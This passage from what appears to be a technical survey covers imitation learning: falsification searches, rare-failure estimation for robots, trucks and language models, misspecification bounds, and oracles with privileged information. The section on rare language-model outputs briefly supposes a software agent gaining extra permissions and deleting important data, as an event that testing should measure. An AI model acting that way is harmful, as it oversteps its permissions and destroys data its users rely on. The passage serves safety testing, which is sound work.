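*Falsification* is a search for a run that breaks a stated requirement, such as "the cart never touches an obstacle". It often uses a score for how close each run came to breaking the requirement, and changes the starting conditions to make that score worse. Developers can combine it with imitation learning by repeating four steps:

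1. Search for runs in which the learner breaks the requirement.
2. Let the oracle take control from states along those runs, and record what it does.
3. Add the new recordings to the training data and retrain the learner.
4. Search again, and stop when the search finds nothing or the time runs out.

DAgger also adds oracle actions for states that the learner reached, but it doesn't seek out failures. For the cart, an ordinary round of DAgger would need about 1,000 runs to encounter one obstacle. Falsification queries the oracle on runs that broke the requirement, so it doesn't correct harmless differences between the learner and the oracle. The final learner may therefore be safer than a DAgger learner even if it agrees with the oracle less.

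Uesato and colleagues reduced their driving agent's failure rate about 20-fold by training it on tracks with sharper turns than those in the test. But a learner can master the known difficult cases and still have the underlying weakness, as the humanoid agent did when it handled all its old failures and still fell in other cases.

Concentrating on rare cases can also make a learner worse at ordinary ones. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a simple classification task. Two networks were each trained on 100 examples from ordinary regions and 10 from unusual ones. The first network's examples covered ten ordinary regions and one unusual region, while the second's covered one ordinary region and ten unusual ones. On the nine unusual regions missing from the first network's training set,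 the second network was 77.2% accurate, compared with 45.4% for the first. On ordinary cases, the second was only 70.8% accurate, compared with 92.4% for the first.

For their robots, He and colleagues therefore kept the original policy and trained a specialist for risky situations. The system switches between the two using a learned risk score. The combined systems failed 59–67% less often than the original policies at walking and handling objects, and 8–25% less often on benchmarks for robots that follow written instructions using camera images. These figures describe the whole system, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the choice of training cases. The risk score ranks situations but doesn't give a calibrated probability of failure, so it can't replace an estimate of the failure rate.

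### Rare failures in a commercial truck

Most research on rare driving failures has used simple controllers. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial self-driving truck planner in simulation. Another vehicle cut in front of the truck, and they added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. In 2,000 runs with random errors, the truck never collided. At 95% confidence, this rules out a collision rate above 0.15% under those conditions. A standard academic driving model collided in 40.1% of runs.

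Two guided methods then found collisions within 300 runs each. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to choose errors that cause a crash, and it succeeded in 94.6% of runs. The second method repeatedly trains a diffusion model on the most dangerous errors found so far, and it caused nine collisions. Both methods chose errors to make the truck crash, so neither result is its failure rate, and Warner and colleagues did not convert the results into one.

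The method that found fewer collisions may have been more informative, because its collisions were more varied and required much more plausible sensor errors. Stress testing tended to find the same kind of crash repeatedly. Warner and colleagues also checked whether braking could still have prevented the nine collisions, and classed four as unavoidable and five as planner failures.

The random errors came from a formula meant to represent the worst sensor the specification allows, not from measurements of a real sensor. Warner and colleagues did not study whether the same crashes would happen on a real road.

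### Estimating rare outputs of language models

A language model samples each token at random, so it can produce a harmful output by chance even when the prompt stays the same. Yang and colleagues estimate how often this happens by changing the model's weights to create a second model that produces harmful outputs more often. They sample texts from the second model and weight each one by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the second.

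Over a long text, these weights can vary enormously. If the second model makes each of 100 tokens 10% less likely than the original does, the weight of that text is about 38,000, and a single such sample can dominate the estimate. Yang and colleagues therefore train the second model both to make the event more likely and to stay close to the original model at every token. They adjust the balance between these aims during training according to how uneven the weights are.

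Training a model to produce an event that almost never happens requires a signal other than the event itself. Uesato and colleagues got this signal from weaker agents, while Yang and colleagues use a related event that is easier to measure. For example, if the rare event is a software agent gaining extra permissions and deleting important data, training could reward the delete command, which is a necessary part of it. The related event may include harmless cases, but it should not leave out important ways of causing the harm, because the model might then rarely produce them.

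They tested the method on two models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, using more than 300 events, mostly the appearance of a particular token in a text of up to 50 tokens. They chose these events because the true probabilities could be checked, not because the events were dangerous. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling, including the cost of training. The estimates were still rough. On the smaller model, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were within a factor of about 16 of the true value, on average across events.

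The check itself is useful for controllers that act at random. Yang and colleagues added up the probability that the model gave the token at each step until it first appeared. A tester who can see a learner's action probabilities could do the same with a dangerous action, without waiting for the learner to take it. This makes rare actions in common states easy to measure, but the tester still has to reach the rare states.

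Other recent methods avoid training a second model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and use its internal activity to periodically shift effort towards unfinished texts that seem more likely to lead to the event. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) looks for prompts that cause extremely long or repetitive answers, without access to the inside of the model. It raises the threshold in stages, so that about a tenth of the cases from one stage would pass the next. A one-in-10,000 event then takes four stages, none of which is rare on its own. The same approach could suit continuous controllers, with the size of the disagreement as the score.

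### When a search finds nothing

If 2,995 random runs contain no disagreement, the developers can rule out a disagreement rate of 0.1% or more with 95% confidence. A guided search of 10,000 runs that finds no disagreement may not support any such bound. If the policy disagrees with the oracle only when there is an obstacle on the track, a search that concentrated on sharp bends and never placed an obstacle would find nothing however long it ran.

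Searches for rare failures do overlook some of them. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a two-dimensional problem with three separate failure regions, where methods that adapt to the failures they find can easily miss the third region and give a biased estimate. Yang and colleagues point out that the weights in a test can look well behaved even when an unseen kind of failure makes the estimate badly wrong. According to *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), common falsification methods usually cover only a limited part of the failure space. The paper proposes an importance sampling estimator with guarantees for a finite number of samples.

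A guided test can support a certificate if the tester knows an upper limit on the weights. Suppose no failing run can have a weight above $w_{\max}$. If N independent runs from a fixed Q contain no failures, then with confidence 1 − δ,

$$p \ \le\ w_{\max}\,\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}$$

The simplest way to limit the weights is to mix ordinary random runs into the test. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses this method, called defensive sampling, to estimate very low error rates for language models. If half of the runs are random, no weight can exceed 2. The cart's developers would then need 5,990 clean runs to rule out a rate of 0.1%, twice as many as in a purely random test, but they could use the other half of the runs to look for failures where the predictor indicates they are likely.

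To need fewer runs than a random test, the tester must know that $w_{\max}$ is below 1, which means that the test picks every possible failure more often than ordinary use does. This requires knowing where failures can occur. If the developers could prove that the cart never collides without an obstacle on the track, they could put an obstacle in every run, drawn from the same distribution as in ordinary use. Each run would then have a weight of 0.001, and 300 clean runs would rule out a collision rate above 1 in 100,000. A random test would need about 300,000 runs. If the proof were wrong and the cart could also collide on an empty track, the 300 runs would provide no evidence about those collisions.

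## What the learner's policy class can represent

How much agreement with the oracle proves depends partly on the learner's policy class. Suppose the cart's controllers base each action only on whether the cart is moving fast and whether there is an obstacle on the track. The oracle brakes for obstacles. On a clear track, it accelerates when the cart is slow and coasts when it is fast. The two conditions combine in four ways and there are three actions, so there are 3⁴ = 81 possible deterministic policies.

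If no recorded run contains an obstacle, the recordings show what the oracle does only in the two clear-track cases. Nine of the 81 policies match every recording, and they differ in how they respond to obstacles. A smaller class, containing only the policies that ignore obstacles, has nine members, and exactly one of them matches every recording. That policy agrees perfectly with the oracle on the recordings but never brakes, because the class doesn't include the oracle.

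A larger policy class is more likely to contain the oracle, but more of its policies will match the oracle on a few recorded runs and differ from it elsewhere. The learning problem is *realizable* if the class contains the oracle and *misspecified* if it doesn't.

### What a perfect fit guarantees

The policies in a class that agree with the oracle on every recorded example form the *version space*. In the cart example, the version space contains nine policies for the large class and one for the small class.

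To see how much its members can differ from the oracle, suppose the developers record n independent runs of a deterministic oracle. Take one policy that disagrees with the oracle somewhere in at least a share q of all runs. It matches all n recordings with probability at most $(1-q)^n$, which is below $e^{-qn}$. The class Π contains at most |Π| such policies, so the probability that any of them matches every recording is at most $|\Pi|e^{-qn}$. Setting this equal to δ and solving for q shows that, with confidence 1 − δ, every policy in the version space satisfies

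$$1 - W \ \le\ \frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where W is whole-path agreement. With 1,000 recorded runs and 99% confidence, the bound is 1.15% for a class of 1,000 policies and 1.84% for a class of one million. The second class is a thousand times larger, but the bound rises by only 60%.

The derivation doesn't assume that the class contains the oracle. The cart's small class excludes the oracle, and the bound still holds for the one policy that fits. After 1,000 clean runs, the bound allows a disagreement rate of up to 0.68%, and the policy's true rate is 0.1%. However, when the class excludes the oracle, the version space may be empty, and then the bound applies to no policy.

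Each run of the cart contains 100 steps, but n is the number of runs. Foster and colleagues explain that longer runs do not reduce the error in general, because the steps within a run depend on each other. They also prove that the 1/n rate can't be improved even for a class of two policies. For example, if obstacles appear in 1 run in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 recorded runs contain none. In that case, a developer choosing between the oracle and the policy that never brakes would have to guess. In their theorem, the expected loss is at least a constant times H/n when each step is worth up to 1, even if the algorithm knows the dynamics and can query the oracle during training.

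### Testing on fresh runs

Most useful classes contain far more than a million policies. For example, a full decision tree of depth 12 has 4,095 tests and 4,096 leaves. If each test compares one of seven inputs with one of 100 possible thresholds, and each leaf chooses one of three actions, there are up to $700^{4095} \times 3^{4096}$ trees. The natural logarithm of that number is about 31,300, so the bound would require about 3.1 million perfectly matched runs to guarantee 99% agreement.

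This overstates the problem, because many of those trees represent the same policy. For two actions, theorists often replace the size of the class with its *VC dimension*, the largest number of states to which the class can assign actions in every possible combination. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, restates the classical result that a class can be learned from labelled examples exactly when this number is finite. For example, there are infinitely many rules of the form "brake above this speed", but their VC dimension is 1, because no such rule can brake at the lower of two speeds and coast at the higher.

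Held-out testing checks a single learner on runs that played no part in its training, so the number of runs it needs does not depend on the size of the policy class. The 459 agreeing runs certify 99% agreement at 99% confidence whether the learner comes from the 81-policy class, the trees or a neural network with billions of weights. The certificate covers only that learner, but unless the class is very small, it needs far fewer runs than a guarantee for the whole class.

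The test can't tell them what to do if the learner fails. They might need more recordings, or they might need a different class.

### Best-in-class error and learning error

Let D(π) = 1 − W be the share of runs in which policy π disagrees with the oracle at least once. Let $\tilde\pi$ be the policy in the class for which D is smallest, and $\hat\pi$ the one that training picks. Then

$$D(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{D(\tilde\pi)}_{\text{best-in-class error}} + \underbrace{D(\hat\pi) - D(\tilde\pi)}_{\text{learning error}}$$

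More data can reduce only the learning error. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) also measures misspecification over whole runs and takes the worse result from two environments.

Learning error also shrinks more slowly when no policy fits perfectly. Suppose the algorithm picks the policy with the fewest recorded runs that contain a mismatch. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to every policy in the class limits the learning error, with confidence 1 − δ, to

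$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Halving this limit takes four times as many runs. A single mismatch no longer rules a policy out, so the algorithm has to distinguish, for example, a policy with 2% disagreement from one with 2.1%.

The next table gives upper limits, at 99% confidence, on the learner's disagreement with the oracle for two policy classes. The first has 1,000 policies, the best of which disagrees with the oracle in 2% of runs. The second is the class of depth-12 trees, assuming the oracle is one of them.

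| Recorded runs | 1,000 policies, misspecified | Depth-12 trees, realizable |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6.9% | no guarantee |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| 10,000,000 | 2.2% | 0.3% |

The small class has the better guarantee until the developers have well over a million runs. Beyond that, its best-in-class error holds it back.

To find out which error is larger, developers can compare how often the learner disagrees with the oracle on its training runs and on fresh ones. If disagreement is low on the training runs and high on the fresh ones, more data will probably help. If it is high on both, the class may be too limited, or the training algorithm may have missed a better policy in the class, since the usual tree-building methods add one test at a time and don't search all possible trees.

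Rounding continuous actions to a finite menu can create a best-in-class error. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) studies this case and concludes that the loss is in general at least on the order of H times the sum of the statistical error and the rounding error, so eliminating one leaves the other. In the reactor example, the coolant flow ranges from 0 to 2. With a menu of 100 evenly spaced flows, the learner could be off by 0.01 after any amount of training, about twice the margin of 0.0051 that Hertneck and colleagues' oracle tolerates. The menu would need at least 197 flows to stay within that margin.

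### A decision tree and a diagonal boundary

Suppose a controller observes a cart's speed and its distance from a stopping point, both scaled between 0 and 1. The oracle brakes whenever the speed exceeds the distance. On a plot of speed against distance, the boundary between braking and not braking is the diagonal of a square.

A standard decision tree tests one number at a time, so each leaf covers a rectangle and the tree's boundary is a staircase. No finite staircase matches the diagonal exactly. A tree of depth d can use its first d − 1 tests to divide the distances into $k = 2^{d-1}$ equal columns, and its last test to compare the speed with a threshold in the middle of the diagonal's range in that column. The tree and the oracle then disagree in two small triangles per column, each with an area of $1/(8k^2)$. Over all k columns, the area of disagreement is

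$$k \cdot \frac{2}{8k^2} = \frac{1}{4k} = \frac{1}{2^{\,d+1}}$$

If the visited states are spread evenly over the square, per-step disagreement is 1.6% for a tree of depth 5 and 0.012% for depth 12.

A controller may spend much of its time near the boundary. A cart that repeatedly brakes and releases as it approaches the stopping point keeps crossing the diagonal. All of the depth-5 tree's mistakes lie where speed and distance differ by less than 1/32. If the cart's states were spread evenly over that band, the depth-5 tree would disagree with the oracle at about 25% of steps instead of 1.6%, and the depth-12 tree would disagree at 0.2%.

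A deeper tree has a smaller best-in-class error, but it also has more thresholds to learn. A tree of depth 12 has 2,048 columns, and the recordings must include states near the diagonal in each one to place its threshold accurately. A tree that could test "speed minus distance is above zero" would avoid this trade-off, because that single test would copy the oracle exactly. A class chosen to suit the oracle can therefore be much smaller and have no best-in-class error.

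### When different game states look the same

Extra depth does not help if the learner's inputs leave out something that affects the oracle's choice. In the Pong experiment of Abdelzad and colleagues, the oracle chose its action from images, while the trees received seven integers computed from four successive colour frames of 210 by 160 pixels. Different game states could produce the same seven integers. If the oracle moves up in some of those states and down in others, every tree must get some of them wrong.

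Let z stand for the seven integers, and P(a | z) for the share of states with those integers in which the oracle chooses action a. The per-step disagreement of any deterministic tree is then at least

$$\sum_z P(z)\,\Big[1 - \max_a P(a \mid z)\Big]$$

For example, if the oracle moves up in 60% of the states that share one set of integers and down in the other 40%, the best tree always moves up in those states and disagrees with the oracle 40% of the time.

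This kind of misspecification can show up in the training data. If a deterministic oracle's recordings contain the same seven integers with two different actions, no deterministic tree can fit them all, so the version space is empty and the developers know that the oracle is outside the class. The absence of such conflicts doesn't prove that the oracle is inside the class. The policies that ignore obstacles fit their recordings perfectly because those recordings contained no obstacles.

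Abdelzad and colleagues blame such conflicts for the near-zero NPL of their cloned Pong trees, which they trained on complete runs. More generally, they expect that no policy class simple enough to verify will contain the oracle, so even the best policy in such a class will have an NPL below the full length of the run.

### How much worse than the best policy a learner can be

Even with unlimited data, cloning may not find the best policy in a misspecified class. Suppose runs last 100 steps and the class has two policies. One disagrees with the oracle at one step in every run. The other disagrees at every step in 2% of runs and never in the rest. Cloning that counts mismatched steps selects the first, because it disagrees on 1% of steps rather than 2%. But the first policy leaves the oracle's path in every run, while the second does so in only 2%.

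For deterministic policies, this kind of cloning can be worse than the best policy by a factor of at most H. Write e(π) for the share of mismatched steps on the oracle's runs. With unlimited data,

$$D(\hat\pi)\ \le\ H\,e(\hat\pi)\ \le\ H\,e(\tilde\pi)\ \le\ H\,D(\tilde\pi)$$

The middle step holds because cloning picks the policy with the smallest e. The outer steps hold because a run with a disagreement has between 1 and H mismatched steps.

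Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, examine whether a better algorithm could avoid this factor, including when policies are random. They use the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions of whole runs, which equals 2D(π) when both policies are deterministic. They look for the smallest *approximation ratio* C such that

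$$D_H^2(\hat\pi, \pi^*)\ \le\ C\,\min_{\pi\in\Pi} D_H^2(\pi, \pi^*) + \text{an error that vanishes as } n \text{ grows}$$

| Training method | Approximation ratio C in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Log-loss cloning, no restrictions on the class | unbounded |
| Log-loss cloning, where no action is more than B times as likely under the oracle as under any policy in the class | order of H log B |
| Any method based on separate losses for each step | at least order of H |
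| The ρ-estimator, which compares policies on whole runs | a constant |

The ratio in the first row is unbounded because log loss is infinite for a policy that assigns zero probability to an action the oracle took. A single recorded action can therefore make a policy that is almost always right rank below a much worse one.

A second example from Rohatgi and colleagues shows that finite penalties can also mislead. Adapted to the cart, the example has 100-step runs and two candidate policies. The oracle always coasts on icy tracks, which make up 0.1% of runs, and always accelerates on other tracks. Policy A matches the oracle except on icy tracks, where it coasts or accelerates with equal probability at each step. Policy B matches the oracle except on wet tracks, which make up 6.9% of runs. On those tracks, its first action is wrong 20% of the time.

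Policy A goes wrong in 0.1% of runs and policy B in 1.4%. But in 1,000 typical recordings, the one icy run adds 100 × ln 2, or about 69, to A's log loss, while the 69 wet runs add 69 × ln 1.25, or about 15, to B's. Log loss therefore selects B, which is 14 times as likely to leave the oracle's path. Recording more runs doesn't change this, because both totals grow in the same proportion. B is selected because log loss penalises A at all 100 steps of the icy run, although that run can only go wrong once.

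The result in the third row of the table holds even with unlimited data, and for some methods that query the oracle during training. The proof uses a class whose best policy is at a squared distance of only $2^{-H}$ from the oracle, which is less than $10^{-30}$ for 100 steps. Rohatgi and colleagues present this as a weakness, because the result doesn't show that every per-step method must lose a factor of H when the best-in-class error is a realistic 1%.

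### Ways to reduce the factor

The ρ-estimator avoids the factor of H because it limits how much any single run can count for or against a policy. But it has to find the policy that does best against its strongest rival in the class, which is impractical for large classes. It works well for a short list, so Rohatgi and colleagues propose splitting the recordings, training one learner by log loss on each of several parts, and using the ρ-estimator on the remaining data to choose among the resulting policies. This makes a bad result much less likely, though the factor of H remains.

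Developers can often read the oracle's action probabilities, especially when the oracle is a large language model. If so, they can also mix a small amount of the oracle's probability into each candidate policy's probability before computing the log loss during training. This keeps every penalty finite and reduces the ratio to roughly the order of H for any policy class.

There may be no efficient way to do much better from recordings alone. Rohatgi and colleagues study a simple class of sequence models that choose each token using a weighted sum of fixed features. They prove that, if a standard problem in cryptography is hard, no efficient algorithm can keep C below every power of H for this class. The proof doesn't cover algorithms that can read the oracle's probabilities. With only two possible tokens, learning in blocks of K steps reduces C to the order of H/K, but computation grows steeply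 with K.

The bound on reward lost to misspecification grows with the square root of C, so it is ten times as large when C is 100 as when C is 1. This bound is a worst case, and a particular learner may do much better.

### Asking the oracle for values

Li studies an oracle that reports values as well as actions. These values are the $Q_h(s,a)$ from the definition of recoverability, calculated as if the oracle takes over after the action. The algorithm can also run policies in the environment, and its goal is to learn a policy whose reward is within ε of the oracle's.

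If the class contains the oracle, the oracle's values are very useful. Ross and Bagnell's algorithm AggreVaTe needs on the order of $(H^2/\varepsilon^2)\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)$ runs. In each run, it queries the value of every action at one state the current learner reaches, then shifts probability towards the policies whose actions have scored well so far.

Li shows that the values may give no statistical advantage if the class doesn't contain the oracle. The proof uses a task shaped like a tree, where each action leads left or right. One hidden route of H − 1 moves earns a reward of 1. If the controller leaves that route before its last move, it ends up in a random final state, where one of two actions earns 1. The correct action in each final state comes from a table of about $2^H$ unrelated entries. The oracle has access to the whole table, while each policy in the class follows one fixed route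 and doesn't use the table.

Because the oracle can earn 1 from almost anywhere, both actions have a value of 1 at every state in the first H − 2 steps, so asking for values there reveals nothing about the hidden route. The algorithm has to either check the possible endpoints one at a time, which takes on the order of |Π| queries, or learn the table, which takes on the order of $2^H$. With 21 steps and a million policies, getting within 1/4 of the oracle's reward takes on the order of a million queries to the oracle or a simulator. In the realizable case, the number of queries depends on the logarithm of a million, which is about 14. Li states this theorem informally and sketches the proof.

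The policy that follows the hidden route earns exactly as much as the oracle, so the class's best-in-class error is zero when measured by reward. The difficulty is finding that policy. Li contrasts this with the guarantee of Rohatgi and colleagues, which measures misspecification by the distance between whole runs. The result also depends on the oracle reporting values instead of showing its own runs, because a single recording would reveal the hidden route if the oracle happened to take it.

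### Practising where the learner can succeed

An algorithm that can practise in the environment doesn't have to copy the oracle's route. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) studies inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the oracle's behaviour and then improves the learner through trial and error. To save effort, some versions start this practice only from states in the oracle's recordings. That can fail when the learner can't follow the oracle's route. For example, if the oracle is a robot with precise balance that crosses a stream on a narrow beam, a clumsier learner may do better to practise on the path to a bridge, which never appears in the recordings.

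The paper proves that it helps to include states reached by good policies that the learner can carry out. It also gives a condition on the policy class under which this training avoids compounding errors. A robot trained this way might cross safely every time and still have an NPL close to zero, because it turns towards the bridge at the start.

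## When the oracle knows or computes more than the learner can

Developers who train an oracle in a simulator can give it facts that the learner will never observe, such as the exact friction under a robot's foot. This *privileged information* makes the oracle better at its task and easier to train. But it can lead the oracle to take actions that the learner cannot know when to take, however large its policy class. As a result, the learner that agrees with the oracle most often may be one of the worst available.

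### Two doors

A controller faces two doors, and a coin toss decides which one is safe. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 1, and opening the other gives a reward of -10. The controller can also look behind the doors first, which reduces its total reward by 0.1. The oracle, unlike the learner, already knows which door is safe, so it opens that door immediately and gets a reward of 1 every time.

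| Learner | Agreement with the oracle's first action | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a door at random | 50% | −4.5 |
| Always opens the left door | 50% | −4.5 |
| Looks, then opens the safe door | 0% | 0.9 |

The best learner never matches the oracle's first action, so its NPL is zero in every run. The first-disagreement bound is therefore consistent with any outcome, although this learner earns only 0.1 less than the oracle. The bound is exact for the learner that opens a door at random. With payoffs spanning 11 and whole-path agreement of 50%, the bound on its loss relative to the oracle is 5.5, which equals its actual loss.

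More imitation doesn't help. A cloned learner never learns to look, because the oracle's recordings contain no examples of looking. DAgger has the same problem, because the oracle would always open a door at the start.

*Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) uses a version of this problem with milder payoffs, and a second version in which the learner cannot look. In the second, the reward for choosing correctly is 2 if the correct door is the left one and 1 if it is the right one, and a wrong choice gives nothing. A learner that copies the oracle opens each door half the time and gets an average reward of 0.75, while one that always opens the left door averages 1. Copying does worse because the oracle's actions show which door is correct but not how large the reward is.

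*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) introduced the term *imitation gap* for the difference between the oracle's policy and the one the learner ends up with. Its method combines imitation with reinforcement learning and adjusts the weight of each during training, so the learner can stop copying the oracle where copying fails.

### What the best imitator learns

Let z be everything the learner observes, R the hidden variable, and $q_R$ the oracle's action probabilities when the hidden variable has the value R. The learner has to use the same probabilities p for every value of R that is compatible with z. Let $\bar q$ be the average of $q_R$ over those values, weighted by how likely each is. The learner's expected loss under forward KL divergence then splits into two parts:

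$$\mathbb{E}_R\big[\mathrm{KL}(q_R \,\|\, p)\big] = \mathbb{E}_R\big[\mathrm{KL}(q_R \,\|\, \bar q)\big] + \mathrm{KL}(\bar q \,\|\, p)$$

This follows from writing $\log(q_R/p)$ as $\log(q_R/\bar q) + \log(\bar q/p)$ and averaging each part over R. The first part doesn't contain p, so training can't change it. The second reaches its minimum, zero, only if p equals $\bar q$. The best imitator therefore chooses each action with the oracle's probability averaged over everything the learner can't see.

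The part that remains is the *mutual information* between the oracle's action and R, which measures how much someone who already knew z would learn about R by seeing that action. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) prove both results in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*. They also show that the best imitator's choices are at least as uncertain as the oracle's are on average.

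In the two-door problem, the oracle opens each door half the time, so the best imitator does too. The oracle's choice reveals which door is safe, which is one bit of information, so the loss can't fall below one bit (about 0.69 in natural logarithms). The learner that looks first has infinite loss because it gives zero probability to both of the oracle's actions.

The remaining loss depends on how the oracle uses its information. If the oracle sees everything but acts only on what the learner can also see, no loss remains.

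Other training objectives average the oracle's actions differently. A learner that minimises the number of mismatches picks the oracle's most frequent action. One that minimises squared error picks the mean, which may be an action the oracle never takes. For example, if an oracle that can see through fog steers left or right around a parked car, depending on which lane is clear, the mean of its steering angles leads into the car.

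If the left door is safe 80% of the time, the best imitator opens it with probability 80%. It picks the safe door in only 68% of runs and earns −2.52 on average. A learner that always opens the left door earns −1.2, and one that looks first still earns 0.9.

### Copying values instead of actions

The learner can also copy the oracle's values, which assume that the oracle takes over after the next action. In *Adaptive Information Gathering via Imitation Learning*, Choudhury, Kapoor and colleagues (2017) use this method to train robots to explore unknown places. Their oracle has the complete map, while the learner has only the measurements it has collected. They prove that the learner in effect averages the oracle's values over all the maps that fit its measurements, then picks the action with the highest average.

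In the two-door problem, opening either door has an average value of −4.5. Looking has a value of 0.9 because the oracle then takes over and opens the safe door. A learner that copies values therefore looks first, although the oracle never does.

But the learner's reason for looking is wrong, because the values are calculated as if the missing information will arrive after one step whatever the learner does. Suppose the learner can also wait, which lowers its reward by 0.05 and reveals nothing. Waiting has a value of 0.95, because the oracle would take over afterwards and open the safe door. The learner would choose to wait, face the same choice at the next step, and wait again.

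Choudhury and colleagues prove that their approach is nearly optimal for exploration problems in which new measurements bring diminishing returns and the robot can travel any distance. They have no such guarantee when the distance is limited.

### When the learner can work out what the oracle saw

Many successful learners learned from oracles with privileged information. In Lee and colleagues' walking robot, the history of joint readings showed how the ground responded to each step. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) generalizes from such cases in robotics that privileged information is safe if the learner can reconstruct it from its own observations.

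Whether it can do so depends partly on how quickly the hidden facts change. Suppose the learner at the two doors has a sensor that identifies the safe door correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. If the safe door stays the same, three readings that agree leave only a 0.14% chance of a mistake. If a new coin toss picks the safe door before every reading, the earlier readings don't help and the chance of a mistake stays at 10%.

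Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, turn this into a comparison between copying an all-seeing oracle and training the learner directly by reinforcement learning. In their model, each observation identifies the true state with probability at least 1 − δ and can otherwise be misleading. The learner acts on its L most recent observations and actions. If the state changes deterministically, and a relative of DAgger has unlimited data, the learner's loss is at most

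$$O(\delta) + 2H\sqrt{S}\,(8\delta)^{L/2}$$

where S is the number of possible states and the total reward lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.1%, 100 states and 100 steps, the second term is 0.13 for L = 4 and 0.001 for L = 6. The first term comes mostly from the early steps, when the learner has seen too little to be sure of the state.

This guarantee fails if the state changes at random. Song and colleagues construct a problem in which no learner can closely reproduce the oracle's runs, however many past observations it uses. In a simple case, the state changes completely at every step, each state requires a different action, and the sensor is wrong 1% of the time. Whole-path agreement over 100 steps is then at most about 37%. Reinforcement learning does not need to reproduce the oracle's runs, and its guarantee in the same model keeps improving as L grows, but the computing time rises exponentially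 with L.

Song and colleagues tested this on simulated walking and running tasks for a two-legged walker, a dog and a humanoid. Without random disturbances, DAgger performed best on all three and took less computing time than direct reinforcement learning. Ordinary cloning was competitive on the walker but not on the dog or the humanoid. When they added random noise to the motors, direct reinforcement learning outperformed DAgger at higher noise levels. It also sometimes improved with a longer history of observations, whereas DAgger didn't.

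The results support copying when the observations are informative, the world is close to deterministic and the learner can query the oracle during training. They come from three tasks in one simulator, so they don't show how much noise a real robot can have before copying becomes the worse choice.

The same study found that a cloned learner's shortfall grew strongly with the horizon, even after adjusting for the length of the run. Foster and colleagues had found little such growth in similar tasks, but their learners could observe everything their oracles could. Song and colleagues therefore suggest that misspecification may be a more important cause of compounding error than a lack of data.

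### An oracle that has read the solution

In *on-policy self-distillation*, the learner and the oracle are the same language model with different prompts. The learner's prompt contains a mathematics problem, and the oracle's also contains a reference solution. The learner writes an attempt, and at each token of it, training moves the learner's probabilities towards the oracle's.

Hossain and colleagues measured how much the reference solution helps. They cut off failed attempts by Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, at points between 10% and 90% of their length, and let the model continue from there. With the reference solution, 77% of the continuations reached the correct answer, compared with 37% without it. With only the final answer, 61% did, and an unrelated solution did not help. When the original attempt had succeeded, 99% of the continuations were correct with the reference solution and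 95% without it.

The oracle's advantage was therefore concentrated on failed attempts, which made up most of the training data. About 72% of the learner's attempts produced no verified answer, mostly because they reached the length limit first. Training was meant to make the learner and the oracle agree, but the share of tokens at which they preferred the same next token fell from 93.2% to 88.8%. The learner also became less certain, as the averaging result predicts. Hossain and colleagues point to another possible cause, a cap on the loss that can push some probabilities the wrong way.

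At the start of training, the content of the hidden solution accounted for only 30% of the KL divergence between oracle and learner. A template that switches the oracle into a reasoning mode accounted for 55%, and the wording around the solution accounted for the rest.

An oracle that knows the answer also has little reason to hesitate. Robert and Qader describe several studies in which such oracles gave lower probability to words like "wait" and "maybe", which often introduce a check or a change of approach. Using these words is like looking behind the doors, because it takes a little time and the learner needs to do it but the oracle doesn't. According to one study they review, training with privileged information made some reasoning models up to 17% worse but helped models that had only been trained to follow instructions.

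*Beyond Absolute Imitation* (Zhang, 2026) shows a more literal failure. A model trained this way referred to a "reference solution" while answering a problem, although its prompt didn't contain one.

### Restricting the oracle

If the oracle can use only what the learner observes, its best policy in the two-door problem is to look first, and the learner can copy it exactly. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, build an oracle of this kind without having to specify by hand which information the two controllers share:

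1. Run the oracle and record what the oracle and the learner would each observe in every state.
2. Train two encoders, one for each kind of observation, to produce nearly the same list of numbers for the same state and different lists for different states. Details that only the oracle can see don't help with this, so the encoders tend to drop them.
3. Train the oracle by reinforcement learning, with that list as its only input. Keep the encoders fixed in this step.
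4. Repeat. At the end, attach the learner's encoder to the oracle's policy.

Keeping the encoders fixed in step 3 is essential. When Mammadov and colleagues let reinforcement learning change them, the privileged information returned, because using it raised the oracle's reward.

The table shows the success rates of learners trained with several methods on tasks where the oracle sees more than the learner. In Corners, the target is one of the four corners of a grid, and only the oracle knows which. In TunnelVision, the oracle sees all the neighbouring squares, while the learner sees only the three in front of it and has to turn to see the others. CollectHealth is a 3D navigation task.

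| Training method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning an unrestricted oracle | 24% | 12% | 28% |
| DAgger with an unrestricted oracle | 38% | 15% | 84% |
| Penalising the oracle for actions the learner can't match | 37% | 74% | 49% |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Reinforcement learning without an oracle | 100% | 100% | 78% |

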